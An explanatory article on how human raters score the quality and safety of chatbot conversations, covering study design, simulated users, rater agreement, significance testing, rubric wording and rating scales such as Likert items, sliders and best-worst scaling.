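# How people rate the quality and safety of machine-generated dialogue: scales, rater agreement and significance tests

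## What is a human rating study of machine-generated dialogue?

A human rating study of machine-generated dialogue is an experiment in which people score conversations that a chatbot has produced. Researchers run such studies to compare chatbots, to find out whether a chatbot behaves safely, or to check an automatic scoring method. They ask people because a conversation has no single correct next line that a computer could compare with the chatbot's reply.

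In a human rating study of machine-generated dialogue, people called raters score the output of at least one system, the chatbot under test. Many papers call raters annotators or evaluators. The items they rate are usually whole conversations, but sometimes single replies. Raters score each item on at least one dimension, a quality that receives its own score, such as coherence (whether the turns fit together) or harmfulness. By convention, N is the number of items and K is the number of raters who score each one.

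The choice of item to rate greatly affects the workload. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), which evaluates chatbots that make recommendations, 109 workers rated 467 dialogues and the 2,235 chatbot turns inside them. They gave 20,962 ratings, each taking about eight seconds.

### Two chatbots and a table of ratings

Suppose a research team wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, talks more coherently and more safely. The team writes 100 scenarios, each a short description of a person and what that person wants. One scenario might describe a tenant who needs help wording a complaint about a broken boiler, and another might describe someone with a bad headache who is thinking of doubling the dose of a painkiller. Each chatbot holds one conversation on each scenario, which makes 100 conversations with each chatbot. Statisticians call this a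 paired design. Because both chatbots face the same scenarios, the team can compare them scenario by scenario, and a hard scenario counts against both.

Three raters then score all 200 conversations without knowing which chatbot produced which. They give each conversation a coherence score from 1 to 5, and they answer yes or no to the question "is anything here unsafe?" A yes is a flag. The raw result is a table with items in rows and raters in columns, and its first four rows might look like this:

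| Scenario | Chatbot | Coherence, rater 1 | Coherence, rater 2 | Coherence, rater 3 | Unsafe? rater 1 | Unsafe? rater 2 | Unsafe? rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (boiler) | A | 4 | 5 | 4 | no | no | no |
| 1 (boiler) | B | 4 | 4 | 3 | no | no | no |
| 2 (headache) | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | no | no | no |
| 2 (headache) | B | 5 | 4 | 4 | no | yes | no |

With N = 200 and K = 3, the full table holds 600 coherence scores and 600 safety answers, from which the team calculates every figure it publishes. The first row averages (4 + 5 + 4) / 3, or 4.33, and the second averages 3.67, so A leads by 0.67 points on the boiler. On the headache, A trails by 1.67. The full study yields a hundred such differences, which the team uses to compare the chatbots. Each row also shows how far the raters agree. In the last row, they nearly agree about coherence, but only one of the three saw a danger, and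 a majority vote would erase that flag.

Large studies seldom ask every rater to score everything, so the first score in one row of the table may come from a different person than the first score in the next. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, rotated six clinicians so that three scored each conversation.

### Where the conversations come from

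The most direct way to collect conversations is to recruit participants, give them a task and let them chat. Only this method provides a real user's side of the conversation, but it is slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 participants worked through the 165 tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service problems. Two participants with the same task will word it differently, and one may give up sooner.

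Many studies therefore use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person from a written profile and can present the same scenario to any number of chatbots. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated people from ten East and Southeast Asian regions who needed practical help and revealed their circumstances gradually. Each of 18 models went through 14,610 of these dialogues, from identical scenarios, which would not be feasible with live participants.

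The drawback of simulating users is that it makes the conversations less realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users write longer and more grammatical messages than real ones and are more easily satisfied, so chatbots may look better in simulation than in use. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, the 31 simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the human participants did, and more capable models did not necessarily simulate users more faithfully. Simulators also don't always follow their instructions. Bentley and colleagues told theirs how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but clinicians' impressions of the finished conversations matched the instructed level in only 36.5% of ratings. A chatbot that seems to handle guarded users well may therefore have been tested on very few of them.

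An agreeable simulated user probably distorts a comparison between two chatbots less than it distorts an absolute score, since it raises the scores of both. But if one chatbot is worse than the other at handling impatient or evasive people, a simulation without such people would hide that difference.

Some researchers have two copies of the system talk to each other instead of using a separate user. This costs little and suits models built to play either role in a conversation. However, the rater is then scoring a dialogue that both copies produced. When one copy says something odd, the other has to respond to it, and the fault spreads through the dialogue.

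Finally, researchers can give every system the same partial conversation and ask only for the next reply. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated every model-written turn on how closely it matched a reference turn in content and style, and on whether it was a reasonable thing to say in context. Using the same conversation for all systems makes the comparison tightly controlled, but it cannot show how a chatbot handles the consequences of its own earlier replies. In *SAFE-Teen*, a study of chatbots in conversation with simulated teenagers, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to single-question safety tests for this reason, arguing that a risk that emerges gradually over many turns is easier to miss than one a user states outright.

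### A typical study

Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026), in *F-Actor*, built a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time and follows instructions about its voice, topic and how often it interrupts. The instructions include a short story for the speakers to act out, such as one speaker playing loud music and the other asking them to turn it down. To test whether the model kept to the story, the team had two copies of it talk to each other.

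Twelve computer science researchers then rated the results from 1 to 5. They compared two versions of the model with the original dialogues from the dataset used to build it. Each of the 80 stories had three items, one from each source, for a total of 240. Each researcher rated all three items for 20 stories, so the study collected 12 × 60 = 720 ratings, three per item. A session lasted 56 minutes on average. The original dialogues scored 4.17, and the two versions of the model scored 3.00 and 2.68.

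This is a typical size for such a study. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Dialogue was the most common task. Among the papers that reported figures, the median was three raters and 170 rated samples.

Safety studies tend to have fewer conversations and more expensive raters. Bentley and colleagues wrote ten user profiles and had three language models play each one. Each of these 30 simulated users talked to three chatbots, which gave 90 conversations. Three licensed clinicians scored every conversation on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot detected a possible suicide risk and whether it guided the user towards human help. The table for this study has 90 × 5 × 3 = 1,350 cells.

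### Validity, reliability and significance

When one chatbot scores 3.00 and another 2.68, a reader may question the result for several separate reasons. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from four decades and sorted the complaints in them into 22 kinds. Their scheme separates the questions of whether a test measures the intended ability, whether human judgments are dependable, and whether the statistics support a claim that one system beats another.

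A score is valid if it measures the quality the researchers care about. The raters in *F-Actor* used criteria about fit with the story. The same criteria, as given to the team's automatic judge, explicitly excluded fluency and engagement, so a score of 3.00 is no evidence about whether anyone would enjoy talking to the model. In the two-chatbot study, the coherence scores would be invalid if raters rewarded long and confident answers instead, and hiring more raters with the same habit would not help.

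Reliability is the extent to which other, equally qualified raters would give the same scores. Züfle and colleagues measured it with Kendall's τ, which compares two people's rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The average τ between raters was 0.52 on individual dialogues, so two people often ranked the same material differently. It was 1.00 when the three systems were ranked as a whole. Averaging over many dialogues does make the result more stable, but perfect agreement on three systems is a weak test of reliability, because there are only six possible orders and most people would have expected the original dialogues to rank first.

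Researchers use a significance test to judge whether the difference between the systems could be due to chance. Eighty other stories would have given somewhat different averages, so the gap has to be compared with this variation. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems did not really differ. Züfle and colleagues report averages 0.32 points apart for their two versions, without such a test. Their ranking may well be correct, but the averages alone are not enough to show that it is.

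A study can do well on validity, rater agreement or statistical significance and badly on the others. Suppose system A scores far higher than system B on coherence, the raters agree almost perfectly, and the p-value is tiny, but the raters were all responding to length. The result is reliable and significant, but it doesn't show that A is more coherent. If the question is good and the raters agree, but the team tried only ten scenarios, the scores may be sound without settling which system is better. A significant difference can also be unimportant, because with enough conversations even a difference too small for any user to notice will be statistically significant.

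Published papers often omit details of their rating studies. In the sample that Mei and colleagues examined, about half gave some reason for the dimensions they chose, 46% reported how much their raters agreed, and 9% reported statistical measures for their results.

### Why people still do the rating

As of 2026, AI judges, which are language models instructed to grade conversations, do most of the scoring. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, tracked this change across 3,334 papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of papers used AI judges before 2023, and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The gap is far wider in the number of conversations scored. In *SAFE-Teen*, an AI judge graded 32,555 conversations and clinicians rated 30.

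Human raters still do some work that is hard to give to AI judges, such as finding out what users experience. If the question is whether people find a chatbot clear, pleasant or tiresome, researchers need to measure people's own reactions, which an AI judge can at best predict. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, automatic checks of task success failed to capture participants' nuanced judgments on eight dimensions of quality.

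Raters may also judge safety. There is no agreed correct answer for what a chatbot should say to someone who hints at suicide. Bentley and colleagues note that universal standards are still missing, so they used the consensus of experienced clinicians as their reference. That consensus can be wrong, but it gives the people who build or regulate chatbots a judgment from professionals who have relevant training and could lose their licences.

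The third use is to check AI judges. *F-Actor*, *SAFE-Teen*, *CultureConverse* and the suicide-risk study all collected human ratings at least partly for this purpose. Yang and colleagues found that, other things equal, papers with an AI judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so AI judges have not simply replaced human raters. But only 16% of the 2025 papers, or about a third of those that used an AI judge, explicitly compared the judge with human evaluation.

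The choice of conversations matters as much as the number of raters. Tan and colleagues recruited 42 annotators and obtained three ratings for each of 1,250 dialogues, a large effort by the standards of the field. But the assistant in those dialogues had seen the hidden list of taboos and success criteria, which the models in the benchmark had not, and assistants that saw the list broke fewer taboos. The annotators therefore checked the judge on dialogues in which the assistant behaved better than the models the judge went on to grade. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians rated 30 conversations, about one for every thousand that the judge scored, so any kind of failure absent from those 30 went unchecked in the rest.

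## Which qualities should raters score, and how should each be defined?

The simplest question to ask raters is how good a conversation was overall. They can answer quickly, but developers learn little from the score about what to fix. One chatbot may score 3.5 because it forgets what the user said, and another because it is dull. A rater who cares about memory will rank the two differently from a rater who cares about liveliness. Safety should also be scored separately, because good grammar should not make up for a dangerous sentence about painkillers. Researchers therefore usually ask about several dimensions, which helps only if raters understand each one and can judge it separately from the others.

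### One word, many meanings

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviews 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019. The papers used 204 names for the qualities that people scored, but the reviewers counted only 71 distinct qualities, judging by the definitions and questions behind those names. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, including grammatical correctness, readability and humanlikeness, and "coherence" had eight. Fluency scores from two papers may therefore measure different things.

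Readers often have no way to find out, because 279 of the 478 evaluations in those papers had no definition of the quality being measured and 311 were reported without the question that raters answered. These omissions also make the count of 15 meanings approximate. When nine of the reviewers independently sorted a trial set of papers, their agreement on which quality was measured was only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

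In fifty cases, the question mixed two to four qualities, for instance by asking how grammatical and readable a text was. A rater who finds a reply grammatical but hard to read must decide which quality counts, and another rater may decide differently. Chatbot studies also use the names of qualities inconsistently. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists more than 27 criteria and reports that nearly half the uses of "fluency" meant grammaticality or naturalness.

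### Typical sets of dimensions

Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, drew eight labels from a survey of earlier dialogue studies. Later researchers have used them as a ready-made list:

| Label | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Do the replies avoid contradicting anything else in the dialogue? |
| Emotion understanding | Does the chatbot recognise the user's emotional state and react suitably? |
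| Engagingness | Do the replies hold the user's interest and serve the user's goals in the conversation? |
| Grammaticality | Are the replies free of errors in grammar and meaning? |
| Informativeness | Do the replies give specific information rather than stock phrases? |
| Proactivity | Does the chatbot actively move the conversation on to suitable topics? |
| Relevance | Do the replies stay on the topic of the preceding turns? |
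| Quality | How good and satisfying is the dialogue overall? |

Comparing the overall quality score with the other seven scores shows which qualities matter to people. In conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, Finch and Choi found that relevance and proactivity rose most clearly with overall quality, while bad grammar did not rule out a high overall score. They could not draw conclusions about consistency or emotion understanding because their chatbot's scores on those two hardly varied.

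Google used shorter lists of yes-or-no questions for two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA. For Meena, in 2020, raters judged whether each reply was sensible and, if so, whether it was specific to the context. The second question was needed because a chatbot that always answers "I don't know" can be sensible most of the time. For LaMDA, in 2022, Google added interestingness (whether a reply would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity), safety (whether it broke any of a set of rules about harm and bias) and groundedness (whether authoritative sources supported its claims about the world).

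As chatbots improved, human evaluations of dialogue scored the basic qualities of fluency and informativeness much less often, Yang and colleagues found in comparing 2025 with 2020. Coherence remained common, and engagingness and appropriateness were the qualities most distinctive of dialogue research. Helpfulness and the absence of toxicity were priorities mainly in papers that used AI judges, so human raters may be checking some safety qualities too rarely.

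### The halo effect and overlapping dimensions

Raters may fail to score even well-defined qualities separately if they let one impression influence every score. For example, a rater who finds a chatbot charming may rate its replies as more relevant and accurate than they are. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after studying how army officers rated their subordinates.

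Researchers look for overlap by calculating the correlation between two dimensions, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely the scores rise and fall together. Suppose one rater in the two-chatbot study scores five conversations on three dimensions:

| Conversation | Coherence | Helpfulness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

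Each column averages 3. To correlate coherence with helpfulness, we subtract 3 from both scores in each row, multiply the two results and add up the rows: (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (0 × 0) + (−1 × −1) + (−2 × −2) = 9. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squared deviations. Both sums are 10, so the correlation is 9/10, or 0.9. For coherence and warmth it is 0.3. In these few conversations, the helpfulness scores add little information beyond the coherence scores, while the warmth scores add a good deal.

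In real data, most dimensions overlap to some extent. *FineD-Eval* (2022) analyses a dataset in which five people rated each dialogue on 11 dimensions, and the correlations between dimensions ranged from 0.38 to 0.88. The researchers treated a correlation of 0.75 or more as strong and sorted ten of the dimensions into six groups. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.79 across 776 conversations. Naturalness overlapped least with the other dimensions, while response quality and task effectiveness overlapped most with each other. But once the researchers averaged the scores for each model, every dimension correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.949 or higher, because a model that was better in one respect tended to be better in all. Any set of dimensions may look redundant when scores are averaged this way, so overlap should be checked at the level of conversations.

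A high correlation between two dimensions can come from a halo effect or from a real link between them. A chatbot that misunderstands a request, for example, is both less coherent and less helpful. Comparing scores across raters can help separate the two explanations. If rater 1's coherence scores correlate at 0.9 with rater 1's own helpfulness scores but at only 0.5 with rater 2's, part of the overlap probably comes from rater 1's general impression of each conversation. The team can reduce the halo effect by having raters score one dimension at a time or by giving different dimensions to different people.

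Something similar happens with AI judges. In *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025), GPT-4 scored all dimensions in a single response, and its reasons for one score included points about other dimensions. For example, it supported high scores for reference resolution (working out what words like "it" refer to) with praise for following the conventions of dialogue. Themis, a judge model that scored each dimension separately, gave reasons that fitted the dimension better. But the judges were different models, so separate scoring may not explain the whole difference.

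### ABC-Eval: marking behaviours instead of giving scores

A more radical remedy is to have raters mark specific events instead of reporting impressions. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, developed a method of this kind called ABC-Eval, short for Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation. The rater goes through a conversation reply by reply and marks whether each of 16 behaviours is present. Ten are faults:

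- The reply is hard to interpret, or it is antisocial.
- It shows a lack of empathy.
- It contradicts common sense, or it gets a fact wrong.
- It contradicts the chatbot's own earlier statements, or it contradicts the user's.
- It repeats earlier information needlessly.
- It ignores the user, or it brings in irrelevant material.

The other six behaviours are showing empathy, using a fact correctly, following up on the previous turn, switching topic, sharing the chatbot's preferences, and sharing its supposed life experiences. A chatbot's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it.

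The team chose its chatbots in October 2021. After piloting six, it dropped two that could not sustain a conversation and kept Blender2, Blender-Decode, BART-FiD-RAG and Emora. Forty-six students held 400 conversations, 100 with each chatbot, averaging 30 messages each. Paid raters who had not taken part in the conversations scored them in four ways. They marked the 16 behaviours, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on Finch and Choi's eight labels, rated whole conversations on the same labels, and compared conversations side by side.

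The pilots showed that a long list of labels overloads raters. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18 when raters had to watch for four to nine labels at once, but 0.49 when each task had one to four. Some of the gain came from better-educated raters in the second pilot, but agreement among graduate-level raters alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. These pilots covered only a handful of conversations. For the main study, the team split the 16 behaviours into eight tasks and required raters to pass a short training course for each task.

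A second rater scored 100 of the conversations to measure agreement. Most behaviour labels had higher agreement than most of the 1-to-5 and side-by-side labels. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports alpha values for ratings of whole conversations from 0.13 for grammaticality to 0.41 for informativeness. For side-by-side choices, alpha ranged from 0.10 for engagingness to 0.51 for consistency.

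Raters still disagreed often about individual behaviours. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) compared two raters' marks for nine of the behaviours on 1,634 replies. The raters agreed on 77% to 95% of replies, depending on the behaviour, largely because most replies did not show it. When one rater marked a self-contradiction, the other marked one in the same reply only 44% of the time. This figure was highest for empathy, at 70%.

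To measure sensitivity, the team counted how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots each label could tell apart at the 5% significance level, with 32 conversations per chatbot. The table gives the average for each method, along with its labour cost at 20 dollars an hour:

| Method | Average pairs told apart, of 6 | Median minutes per conversation | Estimated cost of 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
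| 16 behaviours, reply by reply | 3.31 | 25.6 | $3,414 |
| Eight labels, 1 to 5, reply by reply | 3.25 | 19.9 | $2,658 |
| Eight labels, 1 to 5, whole conversation | 2.25 | 2.8 | $374 |
| Eight labels, side by side | 0.75 | 4.4 per pair | $290 |

On average, the behaviour labels were barely more sensitive than 1-to-5 scores for each reply. Much of the gain over whole-conversation ratings may come from raters reading closely, regardless of the answer format. Individual labels varied widely in sensitivity. Labels for incorrect facts separated all six pairs and those for self-contradictions separated five, whereas the overall quality score for a whole conversation separated one.

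The team also tested each label's importance by measuring how well it predicted the overall quality score from the student who had held the conversation. The two scores came from different people, so one rater's overall impression could not have influenced both. Problems with empathy, relevance, consistency and common sense predicted lower quality scores. Incorrect facts predicted them poorly, even though that label separated every pair of chatbots. Accuracy is still worth scoring, because a student who doesn't notice a false statement will not mark the chatbot down for it.

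In this study, the antisocial label did not distinguish any pair of chatbots, because they almost never insulted their cooperative partners. The label for contradicting the user distinguished only one pair, though Finch and colleagues suggest that the four chatbots may have had similar rates of contradiction by coincidence. The follow-up study with Paek kept the nine labels that were most informative about quality. It dropped the labels for uninterpretable replies, antisocial replies, correct use of facts, follow-ups, topic switches and both kinds of self-disclosure. Raters in the original study took 15.2 minutes per conversation to apply the final set of labels. Finch and colleagues still thought that rating the whole conversation was probably the most efficient way to measure overall quality alone.

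These results describe chatbots from 2021, which contradicted common sense in about 15–20% of replies and ignored the user in about 10%. Such faults are much rarer in current chatbots, and a label that almost never applies cannot distinguish two systems, so the choice of labels needs testing again. Later researchers have mostly borrowed the approach. Finch, Paek and Choi tried ChatGPT-3.5 as the labeller, at about two cents per behaviour per conversation, and its labels matched a person's far less well than a second person's did. *Soda-Eval* (2024) maps the 16 labels onto its own error categories. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), three AI judges checked each message from newer models for 13 humanlike behaviours, using a separate question for each. None of these studies repeats the comparison between rating methods, so it is unclear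 whether marking behaviours still has the advantage.

### How to word a safety question

ABC-Eval's antisocial label is a good example of a carefully worded safety question. Raters identify replies that are insulting, hateful or excessively vulgar, using a definition that lists four signs that count and two that do not, such as arguing in good faith. In the short examples provided, "Your friend sounds annoying" counts as antisocial because it degrades someone the user cares about, while "You're crazy", in reply to praise of pizza, does not count, because it only expresses a different opinion.

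Even so, the question covers only one kind of harm. A chatbot that politely approves a double dose of painkillers would pass. The broad question in the two-chatbot study, "is anything here unsafe?", would catch this reply and harms that nobody had foreseen. But each rater decides what "unsafe" means, so two raters may flag the same conversation for different reasons. A list of specific harms, such as the one in the safety dataset DICES, shows what a flag refers to, but it takes longer to fill in and misses anything not on the list. The team could keep the broad question and ask anyone who answers yes to choose the kind of harm from a list and highlight the harmful sentence.

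Raters should be able to choose more than one label. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions in conversation with vulnerable people, two of the authors labelled the users' states and the chatbots' actions in 300 exchanges. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.66 when only the main labels counted and 0.81 when a secondary label could also match. Part of the apparent disagreement was therefore about which of two fitting labels should be the main one.

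Raters also need to know what to do when they are unsure. Under the ABC-Eval instructions, they judge whether most people would find the reply "shockingly inappropriate in its context". This rule forces an answer, but it sets a high threshold and suits insults better than medical advice, where most people may not notice the danger. An "unsure" button records the doubt, and a follow-up question can establish whether the rater lacks the necessary knowledge, finds the reply ambiguous or considers it borderline. The team must also decide in advance how to count unsure answers. With 5 yes, 10 unsure and 85 no, the unsafe rate is 5% if unsure counts as no, 15% if it counts as yes, and 5.6% if the team discards the unsure answers.

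Finally, the question must specify whether the rater is judging a single reply or the whole exchange. "Yes, that should be fine" is harmless by itself but dangerous after a question about doubling a dose, so raters need at least the preceding turns, though it is less clear how many. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, an AI labeller relabelled a fifth of the dialogues with 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns of context. Replacing the labeller with another model changed three to five times as many labels as extending the context from 4 turns to 16. But those labels described what the user and chatbot were doing at that moment. A harm that builds up gradually, the kind that worried Mock and colleagues, may be visible only in the whole conversation.

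Scoring whole conversations instead of single replies can also make the same chatbot look much less safe. If 1% of its replies are unsafe and the unsafe ones fall at random, about 14% of conversations with 15 replies contain at least one, since 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14.

### Turning a vague criterion into a rubric

Suppose the team first drafts its coherence question as "Rate the coherence of this conversation from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent)." One rater might penalise contradictions, another penalise clumsy sentences, and a third reward long answers. The question needs a definition of coherence and anchors, which are descriptions of what each score means.

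*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) contains a version of grammaticality with five anchors, from entirely correct down to full of errors. A 4 allows "a few minor grammar errors", and a 3 means obvious errors that affect the sentence's expression. This is much better than bare numbers, but raters can still disagree about what is minor. Anchors are easier to apply when they refer to events that a rater can point to, and the behaviours in ABC-Eval supply several. A rewritten coherence question might read as follows:

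**Coherence** is how well the chatbot's replies fit with the rest of the conversation. Raters should look for slips, which are replies that contradict something either speaker said earlier, ignore the user's last message, repeat information for no reason or bring in an unrelated topic. Repetition that confirms or clarifies a point is not a slip. Raters should ignore length, tone, grammar and whether facts about the outside world are correct. If two descriptions on the scale fit, they should give the lower score.

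| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | There are no slips. |
| 4 | There is one slip, and the user can carry on without correcting it. |
| 3 | There are several slips of that kind, or the user has to correct the chatbot and it then recovers. |
| 2 | The chatbot loses track of something the user's request depends on and does not recover, but most of its replies fit. |
| 1 | Most of the replies do not fit the conversation. |

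In the boiler scenario, suppose the tenant says that the heating failed on Monday, but the chatbot writes Thursday in its draft letter. Raters score the conversation 3 if the chatbot corrects the letter when the tenant points out the error, and 2 if it keeps writing Thursday. They give no extra credit for a well-written letter with the wrong day.

One drawback of the rubric is that longer conversations offer more chances for slips, so the team should keep the number of turns similar for both chatbots. It should also try the rubric on about ten conversations before the main study and add the cases on which raters disagree as examples. Finch and colleagues built their training material similarly, from replies that their pilot raters had mislabelled. After the study, the team should publish each quality's name, its definition and the exact wording that raters saw, as Howcroft and colleagues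 recommend.

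## Should raters use a five-point scale, a slider or a side-by-side choice?

Once a team has defined a quality, raters can score each conversation, on a scale of a few points or on a slider, or they can compare two conversations and choose the better one. Scores give at least a rough idea of how good a chatbot is. Choices show only which chatbot is better, but they sometimes reveal differences that scores miss.

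### Likert items and Likert scales

A Likert item is a question or statement that people answer on a short ordered scale. For example, raters might read "The chatbot remembered what the user had said" and choose one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the format in 1932. In his sense, a Likert scale is the sum of the answers to several items about the same quality, but many chatbot papers use the term for a single item.

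The team in the two-chatbot study could replace its coherence question with four statements: the chatbot remembered what the user had said, answered the latest message, stayed on topic, and contradicted itself. The last statement is negative, so the team would subtract its score from 6. A rater who answers 4, 5, 4 and 2 would give a total of 4 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 17 out of 20. One careless answer affects this total less than it would affect a single-question score, but raters would have to give 2,400 coherence answers instead of 600.

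### Points, labels and midpoints

Extra points on a scale help only if raters can use them consistently. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale*, a study of a medical questionnaire, summarises an earlier review by Cox. According to Cox, two or three options carry too little information, more than nine bring no further benefit, and an odd number is better if a neutral answer makes sense. Cox also thought that no single number suits every purpose.

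The range of a rating scale seems to have little effect on how reliably people rate. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The ICC for the average of all 12 students was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on the 0–10 scale and 0.953 on the 0–100 scale. The students could use fractions such as 3.5 on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the scale and not the number of steps.

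AI judges are more sensitive to the range. In the same experiment, their agreement with the students was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), five models scored texts on three tasks, and changing only the scale's design moved about 20% of the texts into another category. A team that uses an AI judge alongside human raters should therefore check its main result on a second scale.

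The words on a scale also affect the answers. According to the literature review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, most studies find that labelling every point makes answers more reliable than labelling only the ends, though some find the opposite. People also choose extreme answers less often when every point has a label. In the pilot for *Reliable and valid NEWS for Chinese seniors*, a survey about neighbourhoods and walking, researchers removed one word, "somewhat", from the two middle answers of a four-point agreement scale. The average standard deviation of the answers fell from 0.92 to 0.67, probably because some people who would otherwise have chosen an extreme chose plain "agree" or "disagree" instead.

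A midpoint is hard to interpret because raters choose it for different reasons. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* mentions people who have no opinion, people who take the first acceptable answer, and people who want to avoid giving a negative one. But without a midpoint, raters who are truly neutral have to lean one way. The coherence rubric makes its midpoint easier to interpret by tying a score of 3 to specific events.

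Approval rates calculated from a five-point scale depend on how researchers count the midpoint. *Male Choice Hypothesis* criticises a series of psychology papers that counted an unlabelled 3 out of 5 as agreement. If 30% of raters choose 4 or 5, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 1 or 2, that rule raises the approval rate from 30% to 70%.

### Why the same score can mean different things

Some raters are stricter than others. This has little effect on a comparison if every rater scores both chatbots, as in the two-chatbot study, because a strict rater lowers both averages by a similar amount. It does more harm when each rater sees only some of the conversations. Suppose strict raters score half a point lower than lenient ones and provide 60% of the scores for A but only 40% of those for B. A's average then drops by 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 points relative to B's because of who rated it.

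Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that their scores also depended heavily on the day of collection, perhaps because different crowdworkers were online. To compare their chatbots, they had to collect all the scores at the same time. A score from an earlier paper is therefore a poor baseline for a new chatbot.

Finally, raters are influenced by what they have just seen. An average conversation looks better after three bad ones, so researchers usually shuffle the order for each rater, but this does not help with order effects inside a conversation. When Smith and colleagues had raters judge each reply and then the whole conversation, the judgments of later replies tended to predict the final score better than those of earlier ones. A chatbot that recovers from a bad start may therefore score higher than one that makes the same mistakes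 at the end.

### Sliders with standardised scores

A slider lets raters choose any number from 0 to 100. Few people could explain the difference between a 71 and a 73, but the fine steps make it easier to correct for each rater's habits. Suppose a strict rater gives three conversations 30, 40 and 50, and a lenient rater gives three others 60, 80 and 100. Their averages are 40 and 80, and their standard deviations are 10 and 20. To standardise the scores, the team subtracts each rater's average and divides by that rater's standard deviation. Both sets become −1, 0 and 1, so the strict rater's 50 is now higher than the lenient rater's 60.

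This correction assumes that the two raters saw conversations of similar quality. If the second rater's conversations really were better, standardising hides the difference. It also sets every rater's average to 0, which removes the absolute level of the scores. A group of dangerous chatbots would have the same average safety score as a group of harmless ones.

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers rate live conversations with sliders. Each worker chatted with five chatbots and a sixth that gave random, scrambled replies. After each conversation, the worker used sliders to show how much they agreed with seven statements, for example that the chatbot was fun to talk to or that it kept repeating itself. Only the ends of the sliders had labels, because the team thought adjectives such as "poor" and "good"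 would make workers less consistent. The team excluded workers who did not score the scrambled chatbot significantly lower than the others, then standardised the remaining scores.

The team ran this study twice on the same ten chatbots: five models, each with and without a written personality. After exclusions, the first run had 1,075 dialogues and the second had 838. The chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at r = 0.969. For single statements, the correlation ranged from 0.646 for sounding robotic to 0.960 for fluency. When the team tested each pair of chatbots for a significant difference at the 5% level, 82% of the conclusions were the same in both runs, so the conclusion changed for about eight of the 45 pairs.

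The correlation of 0.969 is high partly because of which chatbots were tested. In the first run, six had overall scores between 0.17 and 0.53 and the other four scored below zero, a gap that is easy to reproduce. Ji and colleagues also didn't have a group of workers use a five-point scale for comparison. Their results are good evidence that the whole procedure is repeatable, but the strict exclusion of careless workers may have contributed more to this than the sliders did.

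### Magnitude estimation and best-worst scaling

In magnitude estimation, raters score each reply in proportion to a reference. If the reference reply is worth 100, a reply that seems twice as coherent gets 200 and one that seems half as coherent gets 50. Researchers usually take logarithms of these scores before averaging, so that doubling and halving count equally.

In best-worst scaling, raters see a small set of replies and pick the best and the worst. A simple score for a chatbot is the share of sets in which its reply was picked as best minus the share in which it was picked as worst. If its reply was picked as best in 50 of 100 sets and worst in 20, its score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. With three replies in a set, the two picks give a full ranking.

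*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared a six-point Likert item with two versions of magnitude estimation and with ranking replies from best to worst. Each design had 40 crowdworkers, who judged the readability and coherence of three chatbots' replies in 50 conversations. Both versions of magnitude estimation used a human-written reference reply, whose value was always 100 in one version and calculated by a formula in the other.

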